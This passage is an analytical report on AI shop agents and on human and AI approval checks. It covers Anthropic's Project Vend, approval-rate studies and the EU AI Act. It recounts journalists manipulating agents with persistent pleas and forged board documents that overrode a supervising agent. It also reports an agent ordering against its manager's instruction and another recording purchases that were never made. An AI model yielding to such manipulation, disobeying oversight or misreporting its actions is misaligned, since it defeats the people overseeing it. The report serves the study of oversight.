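| Store credits | $10 | 10, worth $100 | 20, worth $200 |
| Total | | $500 | $590 |

In this example, the shop gives away $90 more even though discounts have fallen by 80%. If it had started with 300 discounts instead of 100, the total would have fallen from $900 to $670. In general, if the average value of each kind of concession stays the same,

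change in total = 2R + C − 0.8D − 0.5F,

where R, C, D and F are the amounts the shop originally gave away in refunds, credits, discounts and free items. Anthropic published the changes but not the starting amounts, so we can't tell whether Claudius became less generous overall.

Anthropic says the refunds and credits came "in the place of discounts", but the increase could have other causes. The shop expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco. If sales tripled, refunds could have tripled without becoming more common per sale. Claudius also got a tool for collecting payment before it ordered an item. This protected it from customers who didn't pay, but it would also have led to more legitimate refunds when orders fell through.

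### Eight approvals for every refusal

Seymour was instructed to be strict, but its ratio means it approved about 89% of requests. As with any checker, whether that was too lenient depends on how many requests deserved refusal, which nobody recorded. The table assumes exactly 100 refusals and 800 approvals.

| Requests that deserved refusal | How Seymour picked the 100 it refused | Bad requests it approved |
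|---|---|---|
| 100 | It correctly identified all of them | 0 |
| 100 | At random | 89 |
| 500 | It refused only bad requests | 400 |
| 500 | At random | 444 |

Anthropic had other reasons to think Seymour was too lenient, since its employees were the customers and knew what they had talked the agents into.

The number of refusals may also overstate how often customers ended up without a concession. According to Latent Space, Backlund recalled that Seymour was very strict at first, but would agree to make an exception after Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation. If Anthropic counted each answer separately, a request that Seymour refused and then approved would count as both a refusal and an approval, even though the customer got the concession.

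The agents discussed business in Slack, so Anthropic could have asked people to judge a sample of the requests without seeing Seymour's answers. Even 100 requests would have given a rough idea of how many bad ones Seymour approved. The judges would have needed the customers' original messages as well as Claudius's account of them, because Claudius was arguing on the customers' behalf.

### A manager that shared the shopkeeper's habits

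Anthropic attributes Seymour's shortcomings partly to both agents using the same underlying model, so the manager had many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses and blind spots. It also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. They made business decisions the way "a friend who just wants to be nice" would.

In Berg's mortgage study, the bank's pay rules gave risk managers different interests from loan officers. Andon Labs tried to create a similar difference between Seymour and Claudius using only instructions, which had to compete with Seymour's training.

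Petersson has a related explanation. He thinks that after several hours of talking, the agents' own messages crowded out everything else in the text they were working from, and they went back to being helpful assistants. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two had exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. More forceful instructions eventually reduced this.

Anthropic's explanation and Petersson's have different remedies. If the agents agreed because they had the same training, a manager built on another company's model might disagree more often, though that company may also have trained its model to be helpful. If Claudius wore Seymour down, it might be enough to let Claudius submit each request only once, with no reply to a refusal. Anthropic didn't report trying either remedy.

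The clearest example of both agents missing the same problem was a contract for onions. An employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the employee would buy the onions elsewhere and the two sides would settle the price difference. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. As with Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, the second check failed because the checker lacked the same knowledge as the maker. A different model might also have missed such an obscure law, and most shop managers would have.

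### Changes that helped more than the manager

The shop did become profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results that shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Anthropic doubts that Seymour deserves the credit and says the shop may have made money "in spite of the CEO".

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time instead of guessing, which tended to make prices higher and waits longer. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item, so it was less likely to sell at a loss. These changes gave Claudius better information before it made an offer, which left fewer mistakes for a manager to catch.

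A third agent, Clothius, took over custom products such as T-shirts and stress balls. Anthropic considers it a more successful addition than Seymour, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's and let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. This was a division of labor rather than segregation of duties, because Clothius didn't check Claudius's decisions.

Better instructions also helped curb unwise discounts, and employees were getting tired of pressing for them. Both could account for some of the 80% drop that followed Seymour's arrival. Anthropic also upgraded the model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during the second phase and kept adjusting the system throughout, with no clear boundary between the two phases. It didn't run a similar shop without a manager for comparison, so nobody can separate Seymour's effect from the effects of these other changes.

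Anthropic is also reporting on its own product and has an interest in showing that its models are improving, though this makes its criticism of Seymour more believable. Many of the customers were trying to trick the agents for fun, and they knew more about language models than ordinary shoppers do. They may have made more unreasonable requests than a normal shop would get, but an employee playing a game has less to gain than someone who makes a living from fraudulent refunds.

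### Invented documents in a newsroom

Anthropic also let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system in their office, as Wilkins describes in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius began with $1,000 and at first needed human approval for its orders, but later could spend up to $80 at a time on its own. It resisted outrageous requests until about 70 journalists had access to it. Over some 140 messages, one of them then persuaded it to make everything free for two hours. Another convinced it that charging for goods was against the newspaper's policy.

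Seymour, the second agent, caught the bad decision and ended the giveaway. A reporter responded with fake documents, supposedly from the company's board, that suspended Seymour's authority and halted all for-profit sales. Seymour objected but eventually gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. The test ended after three weeks with the shop about $1,000 in debt, by Wilkins's account.

Better judgement about prices would not have prevented this, because the documents challenged Seymour's authority to decide. A manager's card still works at a till even if a customer produces a letter saying the manager has been suspended. Seymour's authority seems to have depended on who the agents believed was in charge, and customers could influence that belief by sending them text. A milder case occurred in Anthropic's own office during a vote on a name for the new manager. Employees convinced Claudius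 that the vote had elected a human colleague as chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports another explanation from Anthropic, that Claudius may have broken down because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. If so, a persistent customer can weaken an agent's judgement just by continuing to write. This explanation is about Claudius and doesn't explain why Seymour accepted the documents.

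### Later versions of the shop

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs appears to have published new approval figures in 2026. On the podcast, Backlund said that with a newer Claude model, Claudius had become better at not quoting overly low prices, so it had less need for a strict manager. Seymour had moved on to new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests.

Backlund also described a purchase that Seymour had told Claudius not to make. Claudius was already at the checkout and didn't see the message until it had placed the order. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its instructions. A refusal sent as a message works only if the other agent reads it in time and obeys, whereas OpenAI's approval step holds the action until someone approves or rejects it.

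Newer agents may be harder to fool with forged documents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, by asking it to obtain supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a fake letter on hotel notepaper claiming official approval for a request. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it recorded some items as bought when they weren't. The test involved one forged letter, which wasn't an attempt to remove a supervisor, so it didn't repeat the newsroom test.

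Later models may also make the opposite mistake. Latent Space reports that Andon Labs saw Claude avoid refunds in a simulation where AI-run vending businesses competed. A manager built on the same model might readily approve refusing a refund that a customer was owed.

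## People approving the actions of AI agents

Shops that use AI agents for customer service can have a person, rather than an AI manager like Seymour, approve larger refunds. No field study seems to have measured how many bad refunds human approvers catch. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, experiments with simulated tasks, and a large trial in which customer service workers supervised an AI agent but did not approve its refunds.

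### Which refunds wait for a person

Intercom sells an AI customer service agent called Fin. In Fin's sample procedure for a damaged item, the agent looks up the order, checks that the customer is within the return period and asks for a description or photograph of the damage. If it accepts the claim and the refund is below a set limit, such as $100, it issues the refund without asking anyone. Above the limit, it collects the details and hands the case to a member of staff.

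After a handover, the employee has to deal with the customer. Intercom also offers an approval step, which Perrott, in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*, suggests for high-stakes decisions. Fin pauses, an employee reads the context and enters a decision, and Fin resumes the conversation. The employee doesn't have to argue with the customer if she refuses a refund, so she may feel less pressure to approve it than a manager at a till would.

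Some shops consider more than the refund amount when deciding which cases need a person. Torrez, in *[Fin Guidance] Refund and Return Conversations*, gives one shop's instructions to Fin. Under them, Fin must also send a case to a person if the customer threatens legal action or has made several returns. It must offer store credit, an exchange or a repair before it mentions a refund. If a shop sets an approval limit only for refunds, its agent could give away the same amount in store credit without approval.

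OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as a task that suits agents, because it involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. It tells developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its actions can be reversed and how much money is at stake. The software can then pause for checks before using a risky tool. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI also advises developers to plan for human intervention early in deployment, and to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person.

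Some developers want agents to pay fairly large refunds without approval. *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, describes an agent that would pay refunds of up to about $200 by itself. The safeguards would be a hard limit on each refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a record of every action. The limit caps the loss on each refund but not the total, so 50 fraudulent refunds of $190 would cost $9,500 without any of them exceeding it. The pause might not help either, because a refund paid to a convincing liar doesn't register as an error.

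The approver's screen can make checking easier. Intercom's *Handle Shopify refunds and compensation without leaving the Inbox* (2026) describes a sidebar that lets staff issue refunds, gift cards and replacements next to the customer's messages, so they no longer have to switch to a separate Shopify page. The software also logs a reason from a standard list and keeps a record that managers can filter and export for later review.

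### What a 97% approval rate can prove

Most figures on approval come from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than a refund agent would. Until August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

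Anthropic says that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking through reflexively. That may be right, but the rate alone doesn't show it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 commands are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of the commands. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one bad command.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they were willing to refuse some requests. But a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design. Plans are also written in plain language, while judging a command may require technical knowledge.

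Many users turn off approval prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises another Anthropic study, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but the study's text, reproduced in the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cited time pressure, fatigue and too much information as reasons for no longer reviewing requests.

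Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same Anthropic study. They may be watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong, rather than approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, suggests as a hypothesis for later testing that developers who work this way review approval requests less closely. Watching makes sense for code that a developer can restore, but it is riskier for refunds because the customer may already have the money by the time anyone steps in.

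### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic also ran a test with known-bad requests, which is much better evidence than an approval rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks each command.

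Anthropic published enough figures to work out how often the testers and auto mode made the same mistake.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Judging by these figures, a person who checked every command that auto mode allowed would catch six of the 116 dangerous ones, or about 5%. She would catch about 16 if her mistakes were independent of the classifier's. The lower estimate fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a second checker adds less when both miss the same things.

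The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting her company's database.

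Anthropic used the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused in the study, and a checker that refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. In earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

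Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving. Seymour had no such protection from Claudius's pleas on behalf of customers. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's searches, which may contain malicious instructions, so the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Similarly, a refund approver shown only the customer's messages and the proposed amount couldn't tell whether the order existed.

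In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A person approving refunds could make the same mistake by taking a manager's "look after this customer" as permission to pay $500.

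### What the approver can see

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps approvers. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows where the data came from.

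Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with relevant steps linked and their effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

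Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. For a refund, a log could show that the agent had already given the same customer an $86 credit for the same kettle, which an approver couldn't tell from a bare request for $86.

The better-informed volunteers also refused slightly more sound requests. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, it would matter where bad requests are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 refund requests are bad and approvers behave as the volunteers did. Changing from the first screen to the last would stop about nine more bad refunds, but approvers would also turn away about 57 more customers who deserved a refund. Real approvers might not behave this way, because people who expect half of the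 requests to be bad are probably more suspicious than people who rarely see a bad one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found problems with approval in 105 of 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved uninformative prompts, and some involved both. In one case, an agent asked permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained. The reports can't show how often uninformative prompts cause harm, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

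More information doesn't help approvers who don't know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's coding work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely, so an employer couldn't have used their confidence to decide which work to check again.

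### Small purchases outside the task

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions on a day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

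One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven that were outside the task. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The table shows how often people approved actions outside the task when the software asked them.

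| Action | Asked about everything | Asked about flagged actions | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until later, when they usually said yes. Their approval rate isn't directly comparable with the other groups' because the people most opposed to an action could have blocked it in advance and would never have seen the request. Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment.

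The second group answered 10 requests instead of 18 but wasn't noticeably stricter. This doesn't rule out fatigue over a working day, since even the first group spent only about 142 seconds on all its decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests a day may stop more harm than one who gets 500, but supports this only with a thought experiment. Yan's comparison of 10 requests with 18 is too small to test this.

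Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A traveller could reasonably welcome $12 insurance she hadn't asked for, and nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. A shop can define a bad refund more clearly because it has a returns policy, but its approvers may also be tempted to allow something that seems helpful and costs little.

### Customer service workers supervising an AI agent

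The best evidence from real customer service comes from a randomised trial on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 302 of 647 workers supervised an AI agent that answered standard enquiries while they handled other chats themselves. They could take over the agent's chats at any time, and software alerted them when one was going badly, but they didn't approve the agent's individual actions.

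The researchers matched the supervised chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. The table shows how the supervised chats compared.

| What happened | Customer rating out of five | Customers who came back with the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
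| A worker took over before any alert | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer, possibly by chance |
| Nobody took over | 0.86 lower | No clear difference |

Workers did well when the agent lacked the ability to solve a problem, but poorly when the software alerted them to a customer's frustration. In the chats with frustrated customers, they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and took less initiative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the alerts came too late and workers saw little hope of repairing the conversation. These customers may also have been harder to satisfy from the start, since the matching couldn't account for everything that made them angry.

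The employees were paid for these standard chats by the number they handled, with no bonus for quality, so they had little financial reason to rescue a difficult one. The same was true of the technical problems, however, and they handled those well. A refund approver could face a similar situation if the agent asks for a decision only after a long argument with the customer. She might approve the refund to end the argument or refuse it without reading the whole conversation.

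### How often to ask a person

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, is sceptical of frequent human approval. He told The Register that "humans are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree. These companies sell AI products, which are more attractive if customers don't have to pay people to approve everything.

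Brandwine would still use human approval where a firm absolutely needs it. His position is close to that of people who defend sign-off for rare, costly actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which fixed rules block some actions, allow low-risk ones, and leave the rest for a person to decide. Developers sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

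The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how many actions are important enough to need a person's approval. But both assume that people judge well if they aren't asked too often, and the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session, but even then they approved about five in six dangerous commands. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions each and still approved over half of the bad requests when they saw only a short description. An approver whose workload is cut from 500 refunds a day to five may still let most bad refunds through if she sees only an order number and an amount.

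### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an AI system produces.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. A second person who just agrees with the first would not seem to satisfy this rule. Some police, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt from it.

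The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary refund decisions, so Article 14 generally doesn't apply to an agent that makes them. It would usually apply to an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometric identification and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.
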